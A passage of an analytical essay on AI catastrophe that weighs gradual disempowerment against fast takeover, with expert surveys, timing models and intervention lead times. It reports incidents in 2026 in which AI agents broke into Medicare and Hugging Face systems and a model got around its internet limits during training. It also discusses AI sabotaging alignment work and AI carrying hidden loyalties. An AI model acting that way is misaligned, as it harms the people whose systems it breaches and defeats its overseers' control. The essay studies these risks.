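The formula assigns each catastrophe to whichever route finishes it, which can hide how much the other route contributed. David Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one where humanity gets some way into gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment or suffers a much faster takeover. The formula counts that as a fast catastrophe, even if the takeover succeeded only because people had already put AI in charge of most companies and weapons.

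Suppose the chance of a takeover is 2% a year in a society that keeps people in important jobs and 8% a year in one that doesn't. Over ten years, the risk is 18% in the first society and 57% in the second. Gradual disempowerment accounts for most of the second society's risk, even though nobody dies from it directly. One of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* said in an online discussion that this effect on takeover risk was a large part of his interest in the subject.

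The same reasoning can also favour work on fast dangers. If companies are racing to build superintelligence, they have less time to consider how automation is affecting the rest of society. We therefore learn little about which problem is to blame by adding up the final causes of catastrophes.

### If alignment works

The case for slow routes is easiest to see in a world where developers have solved alignment and AI does what its users ask. Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at almost everything. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome of Phase 2, but he thinks humanity may well not get that far. Slow routes are therefore his main concern if humanity survives Phase 1, but not necessarily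 overall.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Mowshowitz expects competition to push people into giving up control. Stopping this would require governments to limit how everyone uses AI. He thinks that is much harder than agreeing to pause the development of more capable systems, which governments have so far failed to do. This may be too pessimistic. Governments routinely let companies make a technology while restricting how people use it, and a visible harm can create support for rules that a predicted harm could not.

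Duvenaud gives a historical reason to doubt that owning everything would protect people. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections. Yet industrialists captured most of the new wealth. Absolute monarchs similarly became figureheads. Both examples show that legal owners and rulers can lose influence without a revolution. But the aristocrats lost it over several generations and most stayed comfortable, so they are a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for extinction.

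Davidson, by contrast, guessed that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is only a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration and a misalignment catastrophe combined.

Slow routes could still be important, because he accepts that they could end in power concentration. His comparison concerns who ends up in control, not how long that takes, so it can't settle how much of the risk comes from slow routes.

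Values make an even larger difference. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed. He expects competition to replace people with beings that mostly pursue growth. When Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he considered a future full of such beings good, Duvenaud said 5% to 10%. Most of his estimate therefore depends on judging that future to be bad, and someone who accepted his forecast but judged it good could think catastrophe unlikely.

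### Whether partial misalignment can last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a concern when AI mostly does what people want but gets some things consistently wrong. If AI seeks power, the danger is a takeover, and if it serves people well, it can warn them and help them stay in charge.

He doubts that the middle state would last. While gradual disempowerment unfolded over several years, companies could have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems could make some progress, every improvement would make them better at finding the next one. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would again point to a takeover. Or they might care only about earning good ratings, in which case people would probably notice the lack of progress, but their attempts to fix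 it could accidentally produce systems that do seek power.

Whether this middle state is unstable depends on how errors pass from one generation of AI to the next. Let e be the percentage of decisions in which a system acts against its users' wishes. Suppose its successor inherits a share *a* of those errors and adds *b* percentage points of new ones, because it does more complicated work that is harder to check:

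next generation's e = a × e + b

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, a system that starts with 20% errors has successors with 12%, 8%, 6% and then 5%. If the first system is perfect, its successors have 2%, 3% and then 3.5%. Both sequences approach 4%, so partial misalignment is the stable outcome. Davidson's argument holds if research drives *b* towards zero, which leads to good alignment, or if *a* is above 1, which makes errors grow with each generation.

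AI systems that can do research quickly are a good reason to expect both numbers to fall. But AI has improved most on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a system serves people's interests over twenty years. Davidson acknowledges that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, and that society might devote a shrinking share of its effort to it.

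Small errors would matter if they all pushed in the same direction. If they diverted 4% of people's remaining influence each year, people would have 29% of their original influence after thirty years. If the errors were random, many would cancel out and people might lose very little.

Some errors could also last because people want to keep them. Users already give higher ratings to some conversations in which a chatbot distorts their beliefs. Davidson describes a future in which companies stop offering truthful AI on some subjects because truthful answers make their products look bad, and governments prefer systems that justify their policies. More alignment research wouldn't help much in that future, since developers would already know how to build a better system.

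A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave another example in the same online discussion. A government builds a slightly superhuman AI system, and officials argue about whether it should care about world peace or put national interests first. The system gets a muddled mix of instructions, which rival factions keep rewriting. It follows them throughout and ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state. Another participant imagined a system that warns a citizen that the country is heading for disempowerment, then refuses to help change the government because that would be illegal.

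Davidson has a partial answer. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would want honest advice for themselves, and even a few honest systems could raise the alarm. After arguing the other side, he found gradual disempowerment more plausible than he had expected, but he still didn't consider it a large risk. His instability argument is persuasive for mistakes that everyone wants to fix, but much weaker for flaws that sell products or help someone win an election.

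### How experts divide the risk

In 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were:

- a single superintelligent system taking over
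- many systems seeking influence
- the pursuit of goals that are easy to measure, as in Christiano's "whimper"
- war
- deliberate misuse

The median probability for each scenario in the survey was between 10% and 12.5%, and it was 20% for all other scenarios together. As a group, the researchers considered no scenario clearly the most likely, but individually they had strong opinions, and 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. The scenarios also overlap, since influence-seeking systems could cause a war. The survey is useful mainly as history, because it took place before ChatGPT and the recent debate on gradual disempowerment.

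Larger surveys usually ask for one total probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI. The second figure should have been lower, since that question covers only some of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much wording can matter. Neither question separates fast disempowerment from slow.

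People who specialise in these risks give higher figures. Fifty-nine attendees at a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The respondents were self-selected, and one attendee complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views. Several respondents added that permanent disempowerment might not be bad if human values still shaped the future, so even the combined figure covers outcomes that may not be equally bad.

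*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a better estimate of fast risk. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI progress is slow until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
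| AI progress is rapid until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the 5% figure were the total fast risk until 2050, S would be 95%, and a slow route that became irreversible that year would need a q of only about 5% to be equally likely. But the question leaves out coups and takeovers that kill few people, as well as slow disempowerment unless many people die within five years. These forecasts therefore can't show that experts consider slow routes unlikely.

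The same experts were more worried about politics. They gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could be slow and serious, but countries have often recovered from it, and most dictatorships would not be existential catastrophes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another survey, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, which can do harm quickly. Power centralisation and unemployment, which usually take longer, were also among the five. Loss of human agency, the item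 closest to gradual disempowerment, was not.

These results are weak evidence about existential risk, because the study's threshold for a catastrophe was so low. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study, gives $100 billion of damage as one example, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The study also covers only five years, which is too short for most slow routes to end in catastrophe.

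The two recent expert panels also seem to disagree widely about near-term harm. If the first panel's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, but their answers on timing imply only about 16% by 2031. Part of the gap comes from overlapping risks and from intangible harms that only the first panel counted, and neither set of figures is precise.

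Some experts think the usual focus on sudden takeover is mistaken. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms such as inequality and fake news. Another said the most pressing current danger was corporations that use AI unethically. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common either opinion is.

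A 2023 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to showing how people disagree about speed. It brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For the sceptics, S is close to 100% this century, so nearly all the danger they see would have to come from slow routes or from fast ones that start much later. Whether they see much danger depends on whether they would consider displacement over four centuries a catastrophe.

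## Whether to work first on the routes that come first

Someone who thinks a slow catastrophe is more likely than a fast one may still have good reason to work on the fast one first. An early danger leaves people less time to work on it, so each extra person may make more difference. This argument is weaker if the slow route becomes irreversible early, or if much of the work on it can't wait.

### Why extra work may achieve more on an early danger

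In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument by comparing safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period much more likely. But only people around then could prepare for early AI, while many more would get the chance to prepare for late AI.

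His argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose a problem is equally likely to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 person-years to solve. Going from 10 to 100 person-years takes 90 more and raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%. The next 25 percentage points take 900 person-years, and the last 25 take 9,000. Cotton-Barratt explains in a separate post that when people are this unsure how hard a problem is, the expected benefit rises roughly in line with the logarithm of total effort. An extra person-year therefore adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total.

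With S for AI that comes soon and L for AI that comes later, his model gives

value of extra work on S ÷ value of extra work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort people will put in before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the institute. In the median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late AI would receive 10 times as much total effort. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable, mainly because of the difference in effort.

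Using the lowest individual estimate for every ratio gives a result of about 0.1, and using the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

He also tried a second model, because the first assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. In the second, effort grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The deadline no longer matters, and extra work is more valuable on whichever problem has received less work so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so in this model work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other.

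These estimates are eleven years old, and early AI now looks much more likely. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour the early danger. The other ratios have probably changed too, but nobody seems to have collected new estimates.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early dangers for a less respectable reason, to avoid looking as though they had wasted their careers. If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving soon, the people who prepare for it will look that way 99% of the time.

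### Comparing a fast route with a slow one

Cotton-Barratt's model compares two dates for AI, but he thought much of the reasoning would apply to other risks. To use it on fast and slow routes, suppose that today's work is equally relevant to both and that people are equally unsure how hard each problem is. The value of one more person-year is then proportional to

probability of the catastrophe ÷ total effort before the point of no return

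The figures below are invented.

| | Probability | Person-years before the point of no return | Relative value of one more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast route | 10% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Slow route, late point of no return | 20% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Slow route, early point of no return | 20% | 2,000 | 5 |

The fast route is half as likely as the slow one. But if the slow route has a late point of no return, the fast route will receive only a tenth as much effort as the slow one, so an extra person-year spent on it is worth five times as much.

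In the last row, the slow catastrophe is just as likely and could take just as many decades to do its damage, but its point of no return comes sooner, leaving time for 2,000 person-years of work beforehand instead of 10,000. That removes the fast route's whole advantage, and with fewer than 2,000 the slow route would deserve priority. Ranking the two dangers by when people start dying would miss this difference.

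The 20% for the slow route is its overall probability, so it already allows for the chance that a fast catastrophe comes first.

The formula makes the first person-year on a neglected problem infinitely valuable, so it can't hold for very small efforts. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* traces logarithmic progress to an assumption that a problem stays equally tractable however much work people have done on it. That assumption may be wrong for a subject as new as gradual disempowerment. The first few researchers might mostly work out what to measure, which would make later researchers more productive, so returns could rise before they fall.

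It may also be hard to move people from one problem to the other. In an online discussion, Duvenaud said that work on AI systems that behave well until they are strong enough to take over still needs more money. He called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready", meaning that fewer projects are ready to start. But he added that the two problems may need different skills. An economist who can study how automation affects tax revenue might add little to research on deceptive AI, however urgent that research is.

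### What to do while a danger is still hard to see

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord gives a reason to leave some work until later. People are "nearsighted" about time, so the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe might learn that another danger mattered more, or that AI companies would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

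Other work gains from an early start. It is better to find out early that people are heading in the wrong direction. Someone who learns a skill early has more years to use it, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by others.

Some tasks also have to be done in sequence. If a research programme has ten stages that each take a year and depend on the one before, ten teams can't finish it in one year. Ord was least sure how much this matters, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

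AI could shorten such sequences, but only the stages that consist of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI doing research might work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

For the slow routes, Ord's considerations seem to favour starting with research into whether people are losing influence and how to measure it, and with training people who could write policy later. Both are much safer to start now than writing detailed policy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a detailed policy written today could easily address the wrong problem.

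In 2014, Ord recommended giving priority to this kind of groundwork for about a decade and doing more direct research after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the survey's date, and about half of those 25 years have passed. By his reasoning, a larger share of the work should now be direct research.

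### Planning without a date

Any such schedule is hard to set because the deadline is so uncertain. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting it soon, has a wide range. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later than that.

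Ord warns against two ways of handling this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until the technology has arrived, when only crude responses would be possible.

He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this, but that people who already specialise in AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival.

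Slow projects can keep most of their expected value despite this uncertainty. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be useless afterwards, it keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same calculation, a five-year project that would achieve twice as much as a quick one is still 1.6 times as good. However, present-day neglect also favours quick work, and Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the effect of AI timing. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after both adjustments.

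When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, which supports Cotton-Barratt's expectation that more people would turn to these problems. But it grew because a few people started early, and research on gradual disempowerment may also need a few people to start early.

If AI arrived late, the world would also have changed by then. By 2035, Ord says, unemployment could be above 10% and the public might accept regulation that seems impossible today. That is a reason to prepare measures against economic disempowerment even if no parliament would pass them now. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that the same danger can have different causes at different dates. If people lost control in 2030, it would probably happen mostly through software, whereas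 by 2050 robots could matter just as much, so work aimed at one date might be of little use at the other.

### The case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people should mostly leave gradual disempowerment for later. By the time a takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would take longer, so people could watch how it unfolds and respond far better than they could now. They could also use AI to help, because descriptions of this route usually involve mildly misaligned systems that have no plan to sabotage the work. If it threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop it. Davidson agrees that the problem will deserve attention once it is happening.

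In Cotton-Barratt's model, work done by AI could greatly reduce the value of human work on the slow route. In the table, the slow route with a late point of no return received 10,000 person-years of work. If AI added the equivalent of a million more, an extra human person-year on that route would be worth about a hundredth as much as before, and about a five-hundredth as much as one on the fast route. It would then be hard to justify working on anything but the fast route.

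However, AI's work counts only if it comes before the point of no return, deals with the right problem and leads someone to act. Suppose that 99.9% of it fails at least one of these conditions. Then only 1,000 of the million person-years count, the total rises from 10,000 to 11,000, and human work today keeps about 91% of its value. The case for waiting therefore depends more on whether people would ask for AI's thinking in time and use it than on how much thinking AI can do.

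### How waiting could go wrong

Gradual disempowerment may not give people the time to respond that Davidson assumes, because it might take only a few years and become irreversible while life still seemed to be improving. Some early steps, such as ending the training of beginners or handing enforcement to AI, would also be hard to undo.

The people who notice the danger may no longer be able to do much about it. One of Davidson's critics compared them to British kings. Medieval kings had a large say in taxes and could spend the money, whereas today's king has almost no say, though the tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power through a process too subtle to notice. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and was deposed. This reader concluded that losing so much power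 involves violence, which makes it more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

That objection is fair, but it doesn't support waiting. Both kings saw what was happening, had strong reasons to stop it and failed. However, their opponents were deliberately trying to take power from them, and people might find it easier to regain influence lost to AI that doesn't seek power.

Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. A researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined a ruler who takes a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it pleases with everything he owns. Each ruler who accepts puts pressure on the others, since anyone who refuses may fall behind. Even rulers who wanted to cooperate could get stuck arguing over how to divide the gains. Davidson replied that a ruler with well-aligned AI could hand over to a system that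 represents his interests, so the story still seems to need misalignment. It probably needs either misalignment or a ruler who doesn't care what happens after his lifetime, and such a ruler isn't hard to imagine.

Good advice from AI may not be enough either. Another participant asked why leaders who could have excellent human advisers so often appoint bad ones. Davidson accepted that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future much worse than it could have been, though he found this less plausible if everyone was going to die. Relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, is therefore harder to leave to AI to catch than the kind in which everyone dies. Duvenaud expects people to notice that AI systems are biased and rely on them anyway, much as they use Wikipedia on political subjects, because almost no one will have a better source. If most people and governments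 consulted systems with the same bias, few could correct it.

The later workers might not turn up at all, because the money to pay them could disappear. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the research on AI risk, had grown by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021 and reached about $46 billion. The paper argued that funders should probably be spending more right away. It listed the FTX Foundation among the important funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November. Anyone who had postponed a project that year because they expected FTX to pay for it later would have lost that funding.

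People can also talk themselves into leaving a problem to others. A reader of Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) described how specialists in one part of society assume the solution will come from a part they know less about. An economist might expect governments to deal with lost wages, while a political scientist expects economic growth to make the problem easy. Deferring work can go wrong in the same way, because the large future effort that justified waiting never happens if each generation of researchers counts on the next.

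### Which problems can wait

These objections don't show that all work on slow routes should start now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse try to separate the problems that people can leave to aligned superintelligence from those they can't.

Their example of work that can wait is searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a bigger search today helps only until that AI arrives, because the AI will then find everything the earlier search found and much more. Waiting also doesn't make the later search harder.

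Waiting for AI that can solve a problem doesn't work if the problem arrives first. For instance, a group might use only moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

It also doesn't work if the chance to act disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it would have little reason to agree to the same deal, because it would be giving up resources it already controls. Greater intelligence could not restore the uncertainty that made the deal attractive to both sides.

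Early work can also make help from AI arrive sooner or reach more people. Civil servants who handle sensitive information often can't use the most powerful models, and changing the rules that stop them takes time. If a government waits until a crisis to change those rules, its officials could go months without access to the best AI advice available.

By these criteria, some of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Economists can work out the best size for a payment to people without wages later, when they will have real data and AI to help analyse it. But whether those people can still force a government to pay depends on leverage they have now and could lose. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for questions like how large the payment should be, but much weaker for questions like whether people can secure it. Testing whether AI gives honest advice about who is losing power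 also can't wait until everyone depends on that advice, because by then people might have no independent way to check it.

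## Which interventions can arrive in time

Starting early helps only if the work also finishes early enough. A measure can prevent a catastrophe if it takes effect before the point of no return. People who wait for a sign of danger also lose the time it takes someone to notice the sign and decide to act, so for them the condition is

time to notice and decide + lead time < warning time

A measure that is already in place can take effect almost immediately. A fire brigade can respond within minutes, but founding one takes months, so a town needs one before the fire starts.

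### How long OpenAI took to respond

Two break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026, neither intended by the company, show how long it can take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In June, an agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

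According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and an internal team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later, on 11 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

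The Medicare breach took far longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

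| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies it | 9 days later | Up to 8 weeks later |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | About 10 days after the breach | 12 weeks after the breach |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 10 days after the breach | 14 weeks after the breach |

The Medicare breach could have served as a warning three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had noticed it. OpenAI found it only by going back through old records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI's wider review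 had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI noticed a third incident much sooner. In September, a research model got around the limits on its internet access during training. A monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about another 2.5 hours before staff stopped it by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An agent working ten times as fast as a person could do about three days' work in that time. OpenAI has since built a system that it says can stop any research job within 35 seconds of being told to.

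The new system removes only part of the delay, because a faster switch doesn't help staff who are unsure whether to use it. OpenAI said the September run continued partly because of confusion about whether staff should stop it, and in June staff had considered the question and decided to carry on. Companies could save more time by deciding in advance which events always stop a run, though they would have to accept some false alarms.

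### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI twice paused more than a single training run. On 18 August, four weeks after the company had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had paused training of its most advanced ("frontier") models and moved resources to safety. It paused again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In the meantime, it blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this exposed.

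These pauses show that a company can stop within weeks when it wants to, but not that it would stop for months while a competitor caught up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even without an incident, companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation and some voluntary steps. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

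Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. These are his median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

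Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the delay. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, whereas a waiting period would slow the feedback loop each time a better model appeared. All the results are uncertain, and those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which he calls generous.

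Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That makes the delay more believable, but competitors can't tell from the filing whether Anthropic will keep to the 14-day rule. Independent evaluators inside the company could check that, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

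Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days are far too short, but they could be enough if researchers are only a few months short of what they need. Nobody knows which is closer to true, and a company that waits to find out may miss the months when a pause would have helped.

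### How long laws take

A law could bind companies that don't want to slow down, but it takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the process, so lawmakers had to add rules for models that the original draft hadn't covered.

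American states have moved faster. In January 2025, a California senator introduced SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect a year later. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so California took nearly two years to get from the first attempt to a law in force. New York's similar RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later.

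Amodei's proposals would need a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for it:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators get access much like an employee's.
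- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities can block training or use of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

If Congress took as long as New York, the waiting period would start in about September 2028, not in January 2027 as in Lifland's calculation. Only voluntary adoption could come close to his date. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones in many areas. A federal law that overrode the states would close the quickest legislative route the United States has had so far.

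Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. By then everyone could see the danger, and officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. A slow loss of influence might never produce an emergency that everyone recognises, but governments can still draft legislation in advance.

### Matching measures to routes

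The table lists warning times alongside measures that might help. All the times are rough, and the lead times apply only if someone with authority wants the measure.

| Route | Warning time | Suitable measures | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated escalation | Minutes in a crisis, years while forces install the systems | Crisis channels, human control of nuclear use | Months to years |
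| Preventive war | Months or years, perhaps none before a cyberattack | Crisis channels, agreements on the pace of AI | Months to years |
| Sudden AI takeover | Perhaps months, possibly none | Training pauses, outside evaluators | Weeks if voluntary, one to two years or more by law |
| Coup | Years if the army still has to buy its machines, otherwise perhaps none | Checks against secret loyalties and unlawful orders | Unknown, because reliable tests don't exist yet |
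| Loss of citizens' leverage | Years, with ambiguous signs | Limits on surveillance, officials who can refuse orders | Years |
| Loss of wages | Possibly under two years once wages start to fall | Taxation, broad ownership of capital | One to two years for a payment, decades for a large fund |
| Cultural change | Years or decades, though people may stop seeing the harm | Measures of human influence, protection of independent judgement | Months to start, years to show a trend |

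Crisis channels have to be set up before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed they needed one. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Human control of nuclear use must also be settled in advance, and a promise isn't enough. Leaders who learn of an attack from a single AI system should have a second source that doesn't depend on that system.

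Governments could require checks against secret loyalties when they buy AI for the army or police, since they have the most influence over a supplier before they pay. Evaluators would need to see the training data and a record of who can change the model, because testing the finished system may not reveal a loyalty that stays dormant. If a government delays these checks until it suspects a plot, it may have to rely on the plotters to carry them out.

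Taxation can make up for lost wages much faster than a public savings fund can. Suppose a government puts 2% of national income into a fund every year, the fund earns 5%, and the economy grows by 3%. The fund's earnings would be about 1.1% of national income after ten years and 2.4% after twenty, while wages today make up about 60% of national income. The fund could grow faster if the government bought shares in AI companies while they were still cheap, but it might pick the wrong companies. Such schemes also take time to organise. Alaskans voted to create their oil fund in 1976 and received the first dividend in 1982.

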